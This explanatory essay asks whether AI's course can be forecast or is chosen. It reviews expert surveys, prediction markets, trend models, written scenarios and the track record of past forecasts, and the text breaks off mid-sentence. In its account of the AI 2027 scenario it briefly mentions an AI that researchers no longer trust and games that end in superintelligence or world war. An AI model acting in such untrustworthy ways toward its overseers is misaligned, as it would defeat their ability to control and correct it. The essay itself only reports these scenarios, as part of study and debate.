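# Can the course of AI be forecast, or is it chosen?

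## What do "forecast" and "chosen" mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work which normally takes human intelligence, such as translating a text or writing software. People who try to work out where AI is heading tend to take one of two approaches. Some measure how fast computing power, investment and test results have grown, and ask how long the growth will last. Others ask what companies, governments and voters will decide, and what they could decide instead.

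The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls the course of AI through 2030 deeply uncertain. It also says the course "is not fixed", because developers, governments, institutions and communities will shape it. The first claim means that nobody knows what will happen, and the second means that people can affect it. Much of the argument about AI's future comes from confusing the two.

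### What a trajectory consists of

A trajectory is the path AI takes over time: what systems can do, when they can do it, who builds them and how people use them. These parts can change at very different times. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it enters widely used products. Measurable effects on productivity, jobs or relations between states come later still. American manufacturing as a whole saw productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects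 no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

Different people act on different parts of this path. Companies decide what to train and release, and investors decide how much the companies can spend. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes leading AI research as the property of a handful of large corporations backed by banks, venture capital and government agencies. Governments also regulate AI and buy it. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write the technical specifications that products are expected to meet. Users also influence the path through how quickly they adopt AI. Software developers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, but according to Bengio and colleagues, medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years while regulators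 approve it and hospitals learn to work with it.

Much of the discussion is about compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The term covers chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> of these. Forecasters like compute because they can measure it, and governments are interested in it because chips are physical goods that officials can count or stop at a border.

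The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers who build them. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several rival definitions, including a legal one based on a fixed amount of training compute and the view that "frontier AI" is just hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold, so the boundary moves as the technology does. A moving boundary is better for discussing trajectories, though a legislator may well want a firmer one.

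A trained AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to what a user types. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download and run it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that other people can also modify it or build on it. The developer cannot recall the copies, so publishing is much harder to reverse than most product decisions.

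A bloc is a leading state together with the companies and allies that depend on its technology. The United States and China each head one.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is, or of when it will come. A well-known example is the forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. AGI means roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In early 2026 the median date was about 2033, meaning that users collectively thought AGI about as likely to arrive before then as after. Sarma and colleagues point out that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. That is partly unavoidable, since nobody can score a forecast unless its terms are concrete enough to check.

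A conditional forecast applies only if some stated event or policy occurs. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study on whether AI progress might speed up so much that two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, put the chance at 8%. They raised it to 18% when asked to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long research projects. The 18% is not an estimate of how likely such systems are to exist.

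The condition in that study is something a forecaster might learn. People in government usually need the condition to be an action they could take. The difference matters because something can help predict an event without causing it. Rain is more likely on days when many people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas will not bring rain. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason officials make little use of forecasts, since knowing that an event has a 20% chance does not help much in working out whether a given policy would change that chance.

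There is some simple arithmetic behind this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous kind of AI system has a 60% chance of appearing by some date if a certain law fails and a 20% chance if it passes, and that the law has one chance in ten of passing. The overall forecast is then

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%.

A forecaster who publishes only the 56% leaves out the most useful thing they know, that the law would cut the danger by two thirds. If the law's chance of passing rises to 50%, the forecast drops to 40% although nothing about the technology has changed. Any unconditional forecast of AI includes guesses about human decisions, even if the forecaster doesn't state them.

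A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, with or without a probability attached. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is probably the most famous. Governments and international bodies tend to write scenarios in sets. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* contains five, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. They also differ in how widely people adopt AI and how far nations cooperate, among other things. The UK Government's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* reminds readers that its scenarios "are not predictions."

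The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes four futures, ranging from a stall to a dramatic acceleration. In the stall, AI levels off soon after 2025, much as the speed of passenger aircraft did around 1960. Progress during 2026 has already taken AI past that plateau. This would count against a forecast, but it matters less for a scenario, because the paper presented the stall only as plausible and worth preparing for.

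Lastly, a plan is a statement of what somebody intends to do. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, set out federal policy on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. We can sensibly ask whether a plan's makers mean it and whether they can carry it out. Plans can also be used in forecasts. For example, OpenAI's announced plan for data centres worth $500 billion gave other people evidence about future compute.

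### Predictable and chosen at the same time

Everyday examples show that whether something can be predicted is independent of whether people choose it, so a predictable outcome can still be one that people choose.

| | People can control it | People cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | Which side of the road people drive on | The tides |
| **Hard to predict** | A close election | The weather a month from now |

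Neither tides nor weather depend on what anyone wants, but astronomers can calculate a tide years ahead, while a weather forecast is of little use beyond a couple of weeks. Choices can be predictable too. People in France will almost certainly drive on the right next year, even though this is purely a convention. It is predictable because it is a choice that each driver has an excellent reason to stick to as long as the others do. Such choices can still change. Sweden moved from the left to the right on a single day in September 1967, four years after its parliament voted for the switch.

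A close election is also decided entirely by human choice, yet no pollster can predict the winner. The voters together control the result completely, but each voter has almost no control over it. "Controllable" is therefore an incomplete description of an outcome unless we add who can control it.

Different parts of AI belong in different cells of this table. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, steadily enough for forecasters to extrapolate. But that growth depends on budgets that company boards approve, and Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut their spending sharply if the revenue does not come. Compute therefore looks more like the rule of the road than the tides, though it is much less secure than that convention. Particular abilities can be closer to the weather. Models improved abruptly at adding large numbers once people prompted them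 to work step by step, and researchers still disagree about how far anyone can foresee such jumps. Whether a divided legislature will pass an AI law in a given year is much like the close election.

### "It will come", "nobody could stop it", "nobody will stop it"

People often use "inevitable" to mean that an outcome will happen, that nobody could prevent it, or that nobody will prevent it. If an outcome happens, nobody prevented it, but somebody might have been able to. The French parliament, for example, could make people drive on the left, even if it never will. Nor will an outcome necessarily happen just because nobody can stop people from pursuing it. Perhaps no government could halt the attempt to build AGI, but the attempt might still fail because the methods ran into a technical limit.

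Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Trends in capability are evidence about whether something will come. Whether anybody could prevent it depends on who controls the means, such as chips or legal powers. Whether anybody will prevent it depends on incentives and politics.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) sorts believers in an AI transformation by how firmly they believe it will come. Strong believers regard it as inevitable. Weaker ones think it likely if certain conditions hold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has named two: that present trends in technology continue, and that machines far more intelligent than humans are feasible. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and called the coming future "unstoppable". That is more than a confident forecast, because it implies that nobody else is able to stop that future, which a curve of rising computer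 performance cannot establish.

People can also slide from saying that something will not happen to saying that it cannot. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, at which most of the witnesses represented the technology industry. Participants dismissed some forms of regulation as infeasible and even anti-American. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of pausing AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." That was a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't show that a pause was impossible, and Blumenthal, as a senator, could have voted for one.

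Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and read a conditional warning as a claim that the outcome is inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, as "explicitly fatalistic". But the institute warns that catastrophe will follow *unless* governments step in, and it proposes a global off-switch for the most advanced systems, which would be pointless if catastrophe were inevitable. The criticism is stronger as an objection to how narrow a choice the institute offers, since it presents one drastic remedy as the only one that could work.

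### Technological determinism and collective choice

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path and societies mostly adapt to it. In Jedlička's account, the strong form holds that technology develops by an internal logic and determines how society changes. The weak form holds that society also influences technology, but that technical momentum has more influence. Both are claims about which causes matter most, and so are more limited than determinism in philosophy, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human decisions.

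Jedlička thinks determinists are right to insist on hard constraints, such as the supply of energy, but wrong to neglect institutions and organised opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland against them. Roland compares a new technology to an open door, which people choose to open when they invent the technology and choose to walk through when they adopt it. One can accept this picture and still forecast with some confidence, because people's decisions about what to invent and adopt are often quite predictable.

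A choice is collective when it binds or coordinates many actors, as a law, a treaty or an industry agreement does. Millions of people have each chosen to use a chatbot, and together their choices have transformed an industry, but they never collectively decided to transform it. Coordination matters most when each party would act differently if it could count on the others. For example, a company may be willing to test its models for longer but refuse to do so alone because it fears a rival will release first.

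A collective choice need not be legally binding. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord counts as a collective choice, though a weak one, because the six companies publicly made the same promises together. How much it coordinates them depends on whether each believes that the other five will keep their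 word.

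## How are AI forecasts made?

AI forecasters mostly survey experts, pool the judgements of a crowd, extend measured trends, or write scenarios. Some forecasters state their guesses about human decisions, but in surveys and markets each participant makes their own guesses, and readers usually don't see them.

### Expert surveys

In a survey, researchers choose a group of experts and define a milestone. They ask each expert when the milestone will arrive, or how likely it is to arrive by a given year, and then combine the answers.

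In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues put such questions to thousands of AI researchers. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It defines "full automation of labour" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. In the combined answers, high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation by 2116. In the same survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164. All these forecasts are now out of date, since the researchers made them before today's AI agents existed.

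The 69-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (2047) and full automation (2116) is hard to justify. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people can also do every job better. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but the definition of full automation requires only that somebody could build them. Perhaps the gap arises because people think of translation or coding when they read "every task" and of surgeons and schoolteachers when they read "any occupation".

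The wording of the question also affects the forecast. Researchers can ask for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, or they can name a year and ask for the chance that the milestone arrives by then. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers, but Sarma and colleagues note that differences in framing can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

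A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. In this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that can outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues. The system had to do this in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

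The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If so, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The panel's 2050 date for AGI is conditional. Multiplying the two figures gives an unconditional chance of roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050. On a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, that chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to two questions may not come from the same people.

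A panel has an advantage over one-off surveys because the same people answer again, so a change in their average shows that some of them changed their minds. When a new sample gives new answers, it is harder to know whether opinion has moved or the researchers have reached different people. The institute asked its panel twice, about nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity sits at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

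In one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked the panel what percentage of panelists would choose each description in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute then presented the answers as probabilities. The two can differ a lot. If everybody were certain that 60% of the panel would choose "moderate", the institute would have reported a 60% chance of moderate progress, even though everybody was certain that "moderate" would be the most common choice. The institute later revised its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

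The same critique also cites a survey that the institute published in 2023. When asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, respondents gave a median of 5%. When asked for it as "1 in X", with some familiar odds for comparison, they gave a figure of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Few people have a settled number in mind for such a question, so their answers depend on how it is asked.

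### Crowd forecasts and prediction markets

A forecasting website such as Metaculus publishes a question with rules for settling it. Users enter their probabilities and revise them whenever they like. The site combines these probabilities into a single forecast and, once the answer is known, scores each user. Scoring gives people a reason to be careful and shows who is good at forecasting. However, it works best for questions that get an answer soon, and forecasts of the year AGI will arrive have not yet been scored.

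The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, runs a similar survey every year that anyone can take. Its combined forecast is the median of the participants' own medians. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the previous round expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the date in Grace's survey for a fairly similar milestone. Some of the difference may come from the later date of this survey, its exclusion of physical tasks, and who took part. People who volunteer to answer questions about AI progress probably expect more of it than the average researcher does.

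In a prediction market, people back their forecasts with money or points. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 38 cents implies a chance of roughly 38%. A trader who believes the chance is 50% can expect to profit by buying at that price. Buying pushes the price up until traders no longer think the contract is cheap.

In late 2025, traders in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a small play-money market, gave a 38% chance that generative AI would assist with between 5% and 10% of American work hours in 2027. They gave 14% to a lower share and 21% to a share between 10% and 15%, with the rest spread over higher figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had predicted 8%. The market's middle estimate was only a little higher, but its prices also show how likely traders thought much lower or higher shares were.

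Prediction markets are less useful for distant events. Even if a contract on AGI in 2045 is obviously mispriced, a trader who buys it ties up money for two decades. Markets are also less useful for forecasting whether AI will kill everyone, because no one would be alive to collect on a correct bet.

### Trend models

A trend model starts from a measurable quantity, such as compute or the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. The forecaster estimates how fast it is growing, decides what level would mark the milestone, and calculates when the trend will reach that level.

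Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, set out an unusually simple example. They wanted to know when AI will fully automate coding, by which they mean that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Their measure is how much AI speeds up the company's coding. A speed-up of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the speed-up minus 1, which is the gain over working without AI. It assumes that this gain grows exponentially, and it needs three numbers. The central estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, were as follows in August 2026:

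- AI currently makes coding 2x as fast.
- The gain doubles every 5 months.
- Full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20x.

The gain therefore has to grow from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19. The number of doublings this takes is

log<sub>2</sub>(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2.

At five months each, that takes about 21 months, from August 2026 to about May 2028. The speed-up would reach 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty. Most of the increase comes near the end, as with any exponential.

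The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x in one study. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, put their speed-up at 4x on average. Judging by the company's surveys, the gain also grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months, because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

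Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change | Time from August 2026 | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| AI currently makes coding 4x as fast | 13 months | September 2027 |
| AI currently makes coding 1.04x as fast | 44 months | April 2030 |
| The gain doubles every 3.6 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Full automation needs a speed-up of 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

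The threshold has surprisingly little effect on the date. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x, the figure from the project's more detailed model, delays the date by less than four months, because fast exponential growth soon makes up the difference. The present speed-up has a much larger effect, and staff at the companies could measure it today.

The same calculation can illustrate the effect of a political choice. Suppose governments restricted compute and the gain then doubled every 10 months instead of every 5. The 10 is invented, and nobody has shown that any particular policy would have this effect. The 4.2 doublings would now take about 42 months, so full coding automation would come in early 2030, 21 months later than without the policy. If governments waited a year before acting, 2.4 of the doublings would already have happened. The rest would take about 18 months at the slower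 pace, so full coding automation would come in early 2029, and the policy would have delayed it by about 9 months instead of 21.

The project's full model also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and for changes in the growth of compute and in the number of human researchers. It combines the coding speed-up with two other measures. The first is METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. The second is the revenue of the leading AI company, which is easy to measure but depends on much besides coding ability.

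Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures led to nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. I would be more impressed if different people had supplied the inputs.

The same three authors chose the numbers for every measure. They concede that their existing views may have influenced their choices, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing. They also adjust the model's output. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030, but Halstead found this overconfident and cut it to 60%.

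These forecasts can change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027* had. By April 2026, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI would probably replace even the best human AI researchers during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed it down much. The May 2028 date for coding is therefore best read as an example of the method, since the forecasters who produced it now expect faster progress.

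### Written scenarios

Trend models produce dates, but they leave out the decisions of presidents, spies and company boards. Scenario writers try to work out what such people would do and what would follow.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. For 2025 and 2026, the writers relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and test results. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research so much in the story that they projected faster progress than those trends would give, and they warn that this part is much less predictable. They thought progress during 2027 might plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described.

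*AI 2027* was written one period at a time until the story reached an ending, then scrapped and written again. About 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, informed its guesses about how people would behave. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players. It opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, and a few end in a world war. The games are useful for finding out what players might try, but less useful for estimating how likely superintelligence is, since they start with much of the progress toward it already made.

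More than 100 people commented on drafts, and the forecasting company FutureSearch made independent estimates for some of the underlying research. The writers first finished an ending in which the race continues. They then started from roughly the same premises and wrote a more hopeful ending, in which the leading company slows down. The two endings diverge when people decide whether to keep using an AI system that researchers no longer trust.

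The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers. In 2025 its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later. If the chance is 20% for 2027 and smaller for every other year, for example, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably come in another year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly.

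Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely as a whole. If a scenario contains ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Detail is still useful because it commits the writers to claims that others can check, as people have since done with *AI 2027*.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five scenarios, each with two endings. The team works at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, which has published an account of the method. They began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have agreed on binding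 limits on AI development.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible sets of answers. The team checked pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an all-out race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not care enough. It then grouped the rest into about ten storylines, drafted them year by year and showed them to 20 outside experts, none of them directly from industry. The experts changed some of the results. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts expected a long standoff, so the final scenario has an ending for each.

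The five scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race, Diplomacy and Takeoff. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few developers control it. The team gave them no probabilities, and the number of scenarios of each kind does not show how likely that kind is. For instance, the team thought a future with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse was not unlikely, but left it out because misuse gave policymakers more to think about.

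Scenarios of this kind are mainly used to test plans. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* assessed more than forty European policy options against all five futures and kept twenty that did well across them. This protects a government from relying entirely on one forecast. But the scenarios have no probabilities, so a policy can fail the test because of a future that hardly anyone expects.

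### Which decisions are already in the forecast?

Investment, export rules, regulation and secrecy all affect how quickly AI advances and who has it. The methods treat them very differently.

| | Investment | Export rules | Regulation | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert surveys** | Each expert's own guess | Each expert's own guess | Each expert's own guess | In the 2026 panel, AGI must be commercially available |
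| **Crowds and markets** | Part of the combined forecast | Part of the combined forecast | Part of the combined forecast | Only public evidence can settle a question |
| **AI Futures Project's model** | Projections from December 2025 | No separate setting | No deliberate slowdown | Relies partly on what companies reveal about their own work |
| ***AI 2027*** | Keeps rising steeply | American controls continue, and China has about 12% of AI compute | No major intervention before AI can do research engineering | The best models stay inside the company, but China steals one |
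| **Centre for Future Generations** | Dries up in Plateau | Hold China back in Big AI and tighten in Arms Race | International limits in Diplomacy | Secret development undermines a pause in one ending |

Because the panel's definition of AGI includes the word "commercially", AGI would not have arrived if a company built a system that met every other condition but its government banned the sale. An expert who expects such a ban should therefore give a later date, even if they think the technology is close. Somebody reading the median cannot tell this expert from one who thinks the technology is difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute has started to ask about some decisions directly. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked the panel when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

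The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* ties the growth of compute to investment. In its scenarios, compute for the largest training runs initially grows 2.5 times a year in Plateau, 3 in Big AI, 3.25 in Arms Race and Diplomacy, and 3.5 in Takeoff. Growth then slows in all of them as power, chips and data run short. Plateau's figure is low partly because the scenario assumes investors lose enthusiasm, so a reader who disagrees with that assumption can change the figure.

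The UK Government's 2030 scenarios leave out anything the government itself might do. Officials can then add a proposed law to each scenario and ask what would change. This design makes sense for Britain, whose policies have a limited effect on frontier AI. It would hardly work for the US government, whose policies are one of the main things that determine what happens.

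## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive cannot be checked yet, but well over a hundred other predictions about AI have come due, on subjects from test scores to company takeovers. Their accuracy depended partly on how far ahead forecasters were looking and partly on whether they were predicting a quantity or somebody's decision.

### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked 421 people what would happen in AI by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About 73% of participants had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Participants expected fast progress, with a median date of 2030 for human-level AI.

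Part of the survey covered benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI models. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while people were still answering, so the starting scores below include its results.

| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
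| Cybench | Hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, apart from Cybench. Some participants misjudged what models could do on this hacking test and also wrongly expected developers to keep quiet about high scores. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because its errors partly cancelled out. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

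Participants' revenue forecasts were much less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

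By contrast, participants overestimated public concern. The median participant thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges would contain it. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% did, so people were slightly too cautious. For revenue, only 58% did. These percentages come from the 111 to 149 people per question who gave usable ranges, who may have been more careful than the other participants.

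Forecasts for 2026 have so far tended to be too low. In January the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI roughly an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. If those odds were right, AI should manage about five of the ten by the end of December. By mid-August it had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. It could probably also make a simple visual novel, and its recent proofs arguably met one of the 20% predictions, about publishable mathematics. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding. The blog judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted overall, but warned that tasks which are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

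### Several years ahead

Over longer periods, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Four of those were about AI benchmarks or contests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

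| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters put the chance of an olympiad gold by 2025 at about 1 in 43. They gave the four results an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups were far too optimistic about green hydrogen, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

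Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

More recent forecasts have had the same trouble with mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 6% a year. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17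 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

An early result does not make a 60% forecast for 2040 wrong, but hardly anyone seems to have thought the proof was close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as saying that forecasters had still expected it in 2035 a week earlier. On Metaculus (2024), the median date for AI to solve any Millennium Prize Problem was also 2035. Only 17 people had forecast there, and their question required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so Alpöge's work with Claude may not meet its terms.

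### Scenarios

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting somewhat faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the pace of each measure with the pace in the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the project averaged by category to stop compute from dominating. A simple average would have given 75%, so this choice made the project's own forecast look worse.

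OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The best model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, below the 85% predicted by mid-2025. METR's time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The published curve contained an error, so readers saw a less accurate forecast than the model produced.

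The project graded itself again in August 2026 and put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. If the pace stayed at 75%, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. The higher grade may not mean progress sped up, because the project had changed the list of measures. For example, it dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench forecast, which had been one of the clearest misses.

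The writers thought their largest error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get. They were also wrong about the Chinese government, which in the story brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes acquiring compute a priority. By August there was no sign of this. They had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but in February its lead looked more like zero to two months. They were roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. One estimate in August put the gap at four months.

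The events in a story are harder to grade than numerical forecasts. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists parallels between the story and events up to April 2026. In the story, the US Department of Defense contracts directly with the leading AI company, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Later in the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or influence. In February 2026, the Defense Secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, though a judge blocked the move. The fictional company also keeps a powerful model secret, while Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to about 40 organisations.

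Some of these matches are loose. Blacklisting a company is different from sidelining its staff, and Anthropic announced Mythos publicly. FutureSearch, which had worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, concedes that it could not measure how many details were right. A list of parallels also leaves out the parts of the story with no real-life counterpart.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published another well-known forecast, the essay *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. Two years later, the keeper of a public scorecard graded eight of its predictions. Three were on track:

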